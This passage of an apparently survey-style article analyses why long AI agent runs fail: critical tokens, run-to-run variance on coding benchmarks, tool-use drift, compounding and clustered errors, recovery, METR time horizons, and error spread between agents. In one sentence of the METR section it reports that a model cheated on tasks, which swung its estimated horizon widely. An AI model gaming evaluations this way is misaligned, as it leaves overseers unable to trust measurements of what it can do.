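In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its solutions to grade-school problems with the twentieth most likely first token, such as "Initially". On average, this token was about 50,000 times less likely than the top one. The rest of the text changed in meaning as well as wording, but accuracy fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%. An opening word is an easy case, though, and an equally improbable digit in the middle of a calculation could ruin the answer.

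### Uncertainty as a shortcut

Because resampling takes so much compute, researchers have looked for ways to find critical tokens with less. One candidate is entropy, which is high where several tokens are about equally likely. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy for more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had almost no entropy, while the top fifth had about as much as a coin toss, or more. High-entropy tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

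Wang and colleagues then changed the temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Raising it on the low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense, while a moderate increase on the high-entropy tokens improved the scores. Lowering it did more harm on the high-entropy tokens than on the low-entropy ones. These results show that high-entropy positions matter as a group, but not that each one is critical.

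Most high-entropy tokens are probably not planning decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of them served to plan the solution. Many of the others only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation. High entropy at a position is therefore a good sign that runs will diverge there, but a much weaker sign that their outcomes will differ.

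A critical token can also come before the mistake. On one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one cliff and from 44% to 16% at another, but neither token was the arithmetic error. The model then wrote "But wait", began to correct itself, and the success rate rose to 80%. About a third of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff still reached the right answer.

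Papers define "critical token" differently. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) counts a token as critical only once the success rate has reached zero and stays near it. Ko and colleagues usually recovered more failed solutions by restarting from before the first cliff than from before a critical token in this narrower sense. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) found that replacing candidate critical tokens improved accuracy more than replacing random ones.

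### Sixty thousand coding runs

An agent's run is much longer than a mathematical solution, and each action changes what the model reads next. The largest study of how such runs vary is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Automated tests check whether the agent's fix works.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. They used their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. They tested each combination at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0, and repeated each setup ten times. This produced 60,000 runs,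 with 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average share of problems solved, with the standard deviation across the ten repetitions.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
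| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

In each setup, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake this variation for a 2-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

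Temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token, did not reduce the spread in any of the six setups. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and by 15 with R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores changed by less than 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems, but the model's training may instead suit temperature 1. The results are consistent with both explanations.

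Results on individual problems vary much more between attempts than the average scores do, because lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out over 500 problems. This variation appears in the gap between pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at temperature 1 solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. In five attempts, it would therefore both succeed and fail at least once on about 37% of the problems. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the figure was 27%.

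The results depended on the problem as well as on chance. If DeepSWE-preview's chance of solving each problem had been 34.4%, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.

Repeated attempts helped even at temperature 0. The largest gain from one attempt to five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

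The runs also diverged early, within about the first 1% of their length for both models. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe these early differences as the start of a cascade that leads to different solutions. Early divergence alone is weak evidence for this, because random sampling makes it almost unavoidable, even between two runs that both succeed. If two independent draws agree 90% of the time at each position, about half of all pairs of runs will have diverged by the seventh token.

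### "Search" and "check"

Their most striking example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the agent had to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, both at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

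The "search" run then looked inside a single file, while the "check" run searched a whole directory. The "search" run found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The "check" run examined the code more widely, found the correct place and solved the task.

At temperature 0, numerical noise mostly changes which token is picked when the top candidates are nearly tied. So "search" and "check" were probably both likely words, which would make this a poor example of a rare token causing a failure.

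The different word also may not have mattered at all. Suppose the agent had a 50% chance of success after either word. Two runs would then end differently half the time, and each time someone could blame the first difference between their texts. Nearly tied tokens later in the run could also have gone either way, including in the step where the agent chose where to insert the method. The different tool call is a more direct possible cause of the failure than the different word, but a single pair of runs can't show that it was the cause either.

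A proper test would start many runs from each version of token 94. If the true success rates were 40% after "search" and 60% after "check", about 95 runs from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a similar pair of runs for another coding agent. In one run, the agent read a test file at its third turn and fixed the bug. In an alternative run from the same point, it read the documentation and failed. The method uses the difference between the two results as a training signal for the choice at turn three, but according to the paper, a single pair doesn't establish what one action caused. The signal can still be useful in training because errors may average out over many pairs.

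### Gradual drift in tool use

Lee (2026) argues in *Capable but Unreliable* that agents usually fail by drifting gradually rather than by taking one early wrong turn. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use 604 tools in applications such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. A task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and each of 22 models attempted each task three times.

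Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 286 succeeded every time and 1,485 failed every time. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within each of the remaining 515 pairs, so differences in the model or the difficulty of the task can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

The first tool an agent chose did not predict its success. In 222 pairs, one of the three runs sometimes began with a different tool from the others. Runs that began with the less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 45.6% to 57.0%), close to the average of about 49% in the mixed pairs. But an unusual first tool might help on some tasks and hurt on others, which would cancel out in this average.

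To follow the rest of the run, Lee listed each task's standard tools, meaning those that more than half of the successful runs used. The list for a given model is made without runs by related models. Lee then measured the overlap between a run's tools and the list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the two sets are identical.

Successful runs had an average overlap 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The gap was −0.002 after 10% of the run, 0.011 after 25%, 0.012 after 50% and 0.015 after 75%. Of these four gaps, only the one at 75% was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.043). This part of the analysis used slightly fewer pairs, and the gap it found at the end of the run was 0.039.

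Unusual tool calls also tended to follow one another. Agents were 22.7 percentage points more likely to call a tool outside the standard list after another such call than after a standard one. Overall, 18.1% of calls were outside the list. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones.

In one task, the agent had to save information about GitHub milestones. The standard tools were for fetching the data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. In one run, GLM-4.6 did all this in six steps. In another, it made the same first five choices but fetched a web page at the sixth step. It then made another 32 unusual calls and never wrote the file.

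### Cause or symptom

Lee treats the gap in tool use as a cause of failure because only random sampling differs between runs of the same model on the same task. But sampling affects more than tool use. It also changes the arguments of each call, the agent's reading of the results and its plan. An agent that enters a wrong date might get an error, try several unusual tools to fix the problem and then fail, in which case the unusual tools would be a symptom of the mistake.

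The gap at the end of the run is especially hard to interpret. The standard list comes from successful runs, so it can include tools that agents use only when the work is nearly done, such as the one that writes the final file. A run that gets stuck halfway never uses those tools, so its failure lowers its overlap with the list.

Unusual calls can also cluster for harmless reasons. If the agent needs to read ten web pages with a tool outside the list, nine more unusual calls follow the first, whether or not reading the pages was a good idea. Lee's calculation accounts for some runs containing more unusual calls overall, but not for stretches of work within a run that need an unusual tool. The effect was also nearly as large in successful runs as in failed ones.

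The data also don't rule out early causes. The gap halfway through the run was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval extended to 0.026, well above the gap estimated at 75% of the run. The measure is also less sensitive early on. If the standard list has five tools and the agent has used only one so far, the overlap can't exceed 0.2 in any run. The timing of the first unusual call had almost no correlation with success, which is better evidence for Lee's view.

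Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both tool use and success, and proposes testing this by copying a run at the 75% point, steering one copy back towards the standard tools and leaving the other alone. Until someone does this, Lee's estimate of how much restarting the worst runs would help depends on the assumption that drift causes failure.

### Early divergence and late differences

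The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the first token that differed, while Lee recorded which tools a run had used. Two runs can differ in wording from the fifth token onwards and still call the same tools for most of the task.

An early token can also contribute to a late difference without deciding the outcome. The success probability moves up or down a little with each token and tool result, until it reaches 1 or 0 when the task ends. Because the value at each point is the average of the possible next values, the expected sum of the squared changes depends only on the starting probability $h_0$:

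$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (h_{t+1}-h_t)^2\right] = h_0(1-h_0)$$

If an agent starts with a 50% chance of success, the squared changes in that chance over the run add up to 0.25 on average. One token that decides the whole outcome would produce that total, and so would 100 changes of 5 percentage points each. The more of the total that comes from large forks, the less can come from gradual drift.

The resampling studies suggest that short reasoning tasks have a few abrupt changes separated by long stretches of little change. For agents, the balance between abrupt and small changes is still unclear. Lee's results are consistent with many small changes, but neither Lee nor Bjarnason and colleagues measured how the success probability changed during a run.

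Measuring the success probability after each tool call would take far less compute than measuring it after each token. For a task with 20 rounds of calls, running 64 continuations from every round would take about as much compute as 640 complete runs, provided the researchers could save and restore the state of every application. The compute for 60,000 complete runs would then be enough to measure how the success probability changes over the course of about 90 runs.

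## Whether errors multiply as a run gets longer

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models that write one token at a time are "doomed". A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he explained why. If every token has the same probability $e$ of taking the text out of the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun wrote that training can reduce $e$ but cannot eliminate the problem.

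The same calculation applies to an agent that takes $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^T$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the longest task an agent can complete with probability $s$ if each step succeeds with probability $p = 1-e$:

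$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A run has a 50% chance of success at 69 steps when the per-step accuracy $p$ is 99%, and at 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks to be ten times as long with the same chance of success, so the formula can support optimism about long runs as well as pessimism.

LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But he was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its premises: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.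 The formula also treats every step as equally important.

A more general version needs none of these premises. The probability that every step is correct is always

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the chance that step $t$ is wrong given that every earlier step was right. What happens after the first mistake has no effect on this number.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

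Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

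Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to be either fully correct or wrong at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, so the long context itself reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfectly accurate.

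Inserting errors into the record lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from training models to produce a likely continuation, since a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Only the first of these effects makes an error-free run less likely. Self-conditioning begins after a mistake, when the run is no longer error-free, and makes the run worse and less likely to recover.

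Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve tasks rather than to continue text. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. But an agent that needs its earlier results can't delete them, and Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

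Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about one in 10,000 per addition.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks, in 10,664 runs. The exponential formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal nevertheless argues that the risk of error rises during a run, because average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But this average includes steps taken after a mistake, and the agents rarely recovered. Accuracy would therefore have fallen even if the risk of a first mistake had stayed the same, because more runs had already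 gone wrong by the last third.

Mittal's tool-use task gives better evidence of a rising risk of error. The agent had to follow a chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links and 13% of runs with 16. If the error rate per link were constant, success would have fallen only to 76%. The success rates of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B also fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Commands that the software could not parse also became more common as the chains got longer, so worse reasoning may not have been the cause.

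### Errors that come in clusters

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of individual wrong steps. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. The agents in the first two groups used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open-weight models. Their runs averaged about 30 steps, and some lasted up to 200.

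A step counted as wrong if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution, even if a later step made up for it. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (1 would be perfect). For the software and computer-use runs, the researchers also checked labels for all the other steps.

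Errors were not independent. In software work, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The simplest model with this property is a two-state chain, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. Let $a$ be the chance of an error after a correct step and $b$ the chance after a wrong one. In the long run, the agent must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it, so the share of wrong steps $\pi$ satisfies $(1-\pi)a = \pi(1-b)$, which gives

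$$\pi = \frac{a}{a+1-b} = \frac{0.030}{0.030+0.596} \approx 4.8\%$$

for software work. The chance of 30 correct steps in a row is the chance that the first is correct, 0.952, times the chance that 29 more follow, $0.97^{29}$. The result is about 39%. If 4.8% of steps were wrong but the errors were independent, the chance would be $0.952^{30}$, or about 23%.

Both calculations give an average of 1.4 wrong steps per run. Clustering puts these errors into fewer runs, so a run with at least one error has 2.4 on average in the chain, compared with 1.9 if errors are independent.

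These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. An agent makes more errors on hard tasks, so a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard and that the next step is more likely to be wrong, even if the first error had no effect on it. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% error rate, the other half have 20%, and errors within each run are independent. In the combined data, a step is wrong 9.5% of the time after a correct step and 19.1% of the time after a wrong one.

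Pooling alone could produce the whole pattern in the software runs. If 12% of runs had a 40.4% error rate at every step and the other 88% had no errors, the combined data would show the same 3.0% and 40.4%. The table compares this extreme case with the other two models for runs of 30 steps. The last row comes from counts that Rahman and colleagues published for software and computer-use runs averaging about 30 steps.

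| | Software: runs with no wrong step | Software: wrong steps per faulty run | Computer use: runs with no wrong step | Computer use: wrong steps per faulty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 23% | 1.9 | 3% | 3.5 |
| Two-state chain | 39% | 2.4 | 18% | 4.1 |
| Pooling alone | 88% | 12 | 81% | 17 |
| Observed | 54% | 2.8 | 55% | 7.5 |

The observed figures lie between the chain and pure pooling in both kinds of work. More than half of the runs had no wrong steps, which is more than the chain predicts. Variation in run length explains part of the gap, because short runs are more likely to be clean. In computer use the gap is probably too large for that to be the main reason, so the mix of easy and hard tasks must account for much of the apparent dependence between errors. The 11-fold and 14-fold jumps that Rahman and colleagues report therefore probably overstate how much one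 error raises the risk of another.

A better estimate would compare runs of the same model on the same task. Lee's study of tool use, described in the previous section, made this comparison and still found that unusual calls followed one another, but an unusual call is not necessarily a mistake.

### Does clustering make success fall faster?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that clustered errors make long tasks fail even more often than the exponential formula predicts. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. With a standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long tasks (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52.1% on very long tasks. They attribute the decline to a positive correlation between errors, because an agent that becomes confused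 tends to stay that way.

For a given error rate per step, positive correlation between errors raises the chance of an error-free run. Suppose two steps are each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are wrong in 1% of runs and both are right in 81%. If the errors are correlated so that both steps are wrong in 5% of runs, both are right in $1 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 85\%$. In the extreme case, where either all steps are wrong or none are, 90% of runs are error-free however long they last.

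The mathematical argument in the paper's appendix has a sign error. Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation makes the number of errors vary more between runs. They then conclude that the chance of no errors is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\epsilon T - \frac{\rho\epsilon^2 T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $\rho$ measures the correlation. For two steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the correlation in the example above ($\rho = 4$), this limit is 79%, but the true value is 85%. The correlation term should raise the probability, not lower it.

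Their measurements don't show a consistent faster-than-exponential decline either. They treat a long task as four times the length of a short one, so the exponential prediction is the short-task success rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral 24B, for example, solved 62.6% of the long tasks against a prediction of 29.5%. The other two did worse. Qwen3 30B solved 22.2% against a prediction of 33.0%, and GLM-4.5 Air fell about 2 points short, well within the sampling error.

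On medium tasks, which count as twice the length of short ones in the formula, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo solved 12.1%, less than half of the predicted 28.6%. But it also solved 12.1% of long tasks, more than the predicted 8.2%.

The time a person needs to do a task is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes can take only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length take 15 to 25. Partial-credit scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for short tasks to 0.44 for very long ones, but scores on document tasks barely changed.

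When success falls faster than exponentially, a rising error rate explains it better than correlation does. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 0.1% at step 1, 0.2% at step 2 and so on. About 63% of runs then get through 30 steps without error, but only 15% get through 60. With a constant error rate that also got 63% of runs through 30 steps, 39% would get through 60. Sinha and colleagues' smaller models had a rising error rate even when their record was fully correct.

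Steps can also be harder in longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first part of a task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign of correlated errors, but a simpler explanation would be that the first part was harder in the longer tasks. Their software also stopped any run that used 120,000 tokens of input, and long tasks were presumably more likely to reach that limit.

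Rahman and colleagues' data give mixed evidence on whether the error rate rises during a run. If the chance of a mistake were the same at every step, most first mistakes would come in the first half of a run, because a run can have only one first mistake. In faulty software runs, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median length was 23 steps, which suggests a rising rate. In computer-use runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median length was 24 steps, which is consistent with a constant rate.

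Pooling easy and hard tasks makes average success fall more slowly than the formula predicts. If half of the tasks have a 0.1% error rate per step and half have 10%, average success is 67% at 10 steps and 49% at 40. Extrapolating from the 10-step result with the formula would give only 20% at 40. As tasks get longer, a growing share of the successes comes from the easy half. Mittal's projections seem to show the same effect. The projected success rate is 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100, supposedly based on an average step accuracy of 61%, but $0.61^8$ is only about 2%. The projections make sense only as averages over many combinations of model and task, some of which almost never fail.

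### How many tokens matter

Another reply to LeCun is that most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ "key" tokens and the rest, each with its own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

One estimate is that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. None of the studies behind it measured where errors occur, though it is sometimes taken to mean that errors concentrate in those tokens. One study found that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. Others found that changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the words in an input could reverse a model's decision. An error in a token that depends only on nearby text, such as a digit in a sum, can still ruin an answer.

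Even if all errors occurred in 9% of tokens, the chance of success would still decline exponentially, only more slowly, unless the number of these key tokens grew more slowly than the text. The table shows the chance of a correct text if key tokens have an error rate of 1% and the others have none.

| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
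| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 more for each tenfold increase, from 30 | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Always 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favor slow growth or a fixed maximum, arguing that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. A fixed maximum seems unlikely for an agent, because a task with 200 dependent steps probably contains more critical decisions than one with 20. However, an agent that writes twice as much explanation at each step doesn't necessarily face more critical decisions.

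The resampling studies in the previous section support the weaker claim that tokens differ greatly in importance. An average error rate per token is therefore weak evidence of whether a run will succeed, unless we also know which tokens the errors affect.

### Recovery

LeCun's definition of $e$ excludes recovery. The tree of correct answers contains every opening from which a correct answer can still follow, so a text that leaves the tree can never return. But if a corrected answer counts as correct, a mistake that the model goes on to correct does not take the text out of the tree. For example, Qwen3-4B's text had not left the tree when the model began to correct its arithmetic in the earlier example. The value of $e$ can therefore be far lower than the rate of mistakes. The exponential argument looks strongest when it combines this strict definition with the much higher rate at which models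 visibly make mistakes.

Miranda proposes a model in which an agent that goes off track can get back. If it goes off track with probability $f$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, its chance of being on track after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{f+r} + \frac{f}{f+r}(1-f-r)^T$$

With $f$ at 1% and $r$ at 5%, this chance never falls below 83%. Without recovery, it would fall to 5% after 300 steps. Miranda suggests testing which model better fits systems that can check their work, for instance by running a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

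A wrong step can leave a run off track even when later steps are correct. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct. They therefore counted a run as recovered only if it solved the task.

By that measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, with rates of 72% in software work and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing test that the repair worked. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they noticed it, while computer-use agents recovered in 18% when they did and 16% when they did not. These comparisons rely on another model's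 judgment of whether the agent had noticed.

In software work, a wrong step only weakly predicted failure. The published percentages imply that runs without a wrong step solved the task about 77% of the time, compared with 72% for runs with one. In computer use, the figures were about 52% and 19%. Hard tasks may explain part of that larger difference, because they cause both more mistakes and more failures.

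About 43% of the failed runs contained no step that the annotators marked as wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as gradual, the result of several weak decisions, though the annotators may have missed a mistake in some of the runs. In either case, multiplying the success rates of individual steps would not have predicted these failures.

Even if an agent can recover from most errors, its success rate still declines exponentially with run length if some errors are permanent. Suppose 3% of steps are wrong and one error in ten cannot be undone. If the agent repairs all the others, its success rate halves every 231 steps, instead of every 23 with no recovery.

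The assumption that an agent cannot recover from an error is true by definition for catastrophic outcomes. The chance of avoiding one is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so it can only fall as the run gets longer. As with rare tokens, nearly all of the risk may come from a few steps, or even from a single clean-up command.

### How long runs have become

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

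When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of human work, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict from its 50% horizon.

Differences between tasks of similar length are probably the main reason. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. DeepSWE-preview's results on coding problems were split in much the same way. Task length is therefore a much weaker predictor of whether the agent will fail than the exponential formula assumes.

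By 2026 METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 took a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also depended on how METR counted cheating. In June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

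METR published new results on longer tasks on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The models did worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

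These results rule out any fixed ceiling of a few hundred tokens or steps, but they don't refute LeCun's formula. An agent's horizon can grow because it makes fewer mistakes or because it repairs more of them, and we can't tell which from a success rate. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

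A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how long a task an agent can complete with a low risk of failure. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. If its success rate changed with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, the limit would be about 9 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

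## How errors pass between communicating agents

Developers often divide a long task among several agents, each with its own instructions and context. One agent might collect figures, another calculate with them, and a third write the report. One agent's error can then reach others that never saw the evidence it came from.

### How a random draw becomes evidence

Suppose an intake agent reads a garbled delivery note and has to record what went wrong with a parcel. It gives "damaged" a probability of 0.55 and "late" 0.40, and it draws "late". The refund agent then receives the sentence "The parcel arrived late." That sentence doesn't show that the intake agent would have written something else in 60% of draws.

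*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes pipelines in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without confidence scores, a record of where each claim came from, or the source documents. Software could also pass on the token probabilities, where the vendor still provides them. They would be only a rough guide to how reliable a claim is, because a token's probability depends on the wording as well as the facts.

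Shared memory and retrieved documents can make the problem worse. If the intake agent saves its sentence to a shared customer record, three other agents may read it and repeat it in their own notes. An agent that later searches the notes finds four statements that the parcel was late, all from one random draw. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that stored errors can look like corroboration when they are retrieved later, and that agreement between agents is not necessarily independent evidence.

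*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs. Typically, an agent wrote a false belief into the task state and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it. Errors first produced a visible symptom a median of five recorded hops after they began. In 90% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents didn't use it. Because every run in the sample failed, these figures don't show how often agents catch an error in time.

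### Adoption and false consensus

An agent may mention an error only to reject it, so counting mentions would overstate how far the error has spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having *adopted* a false claim if its output implies the claim or relies on it. An output relies on a claim if the output's conclusion or action would no longer hold without that claim. For example, if a note wrongly says that a parcel was late, a refund agent that applies the compensation rate for late parcels has adopted the error, even if it never writes the word "late". Writing "the note says late, but the photo shows a broken box" would not count as adoption, because the agent is rejecting the claim.

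Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$, and let $S(t)$ be the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents. The system has reached *false consensus* when $S(t)$ rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The agents don't have to vote or declare that they agree.

### When an error can keep spreading

Suppose five agents read each message, and each has a 0.3 probability of adopting and repeating an error in it. One agent that repeats the error then passes it to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. If each of those agents also has five new readers, the expected number of newly affected agents grows by half in every generation and reaches about 58 in the tenth.

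The error can still die out by chance. All five readers of the first message reject it 17% of the time. The probability $q$ that the outbreak eventually dies out satisfies

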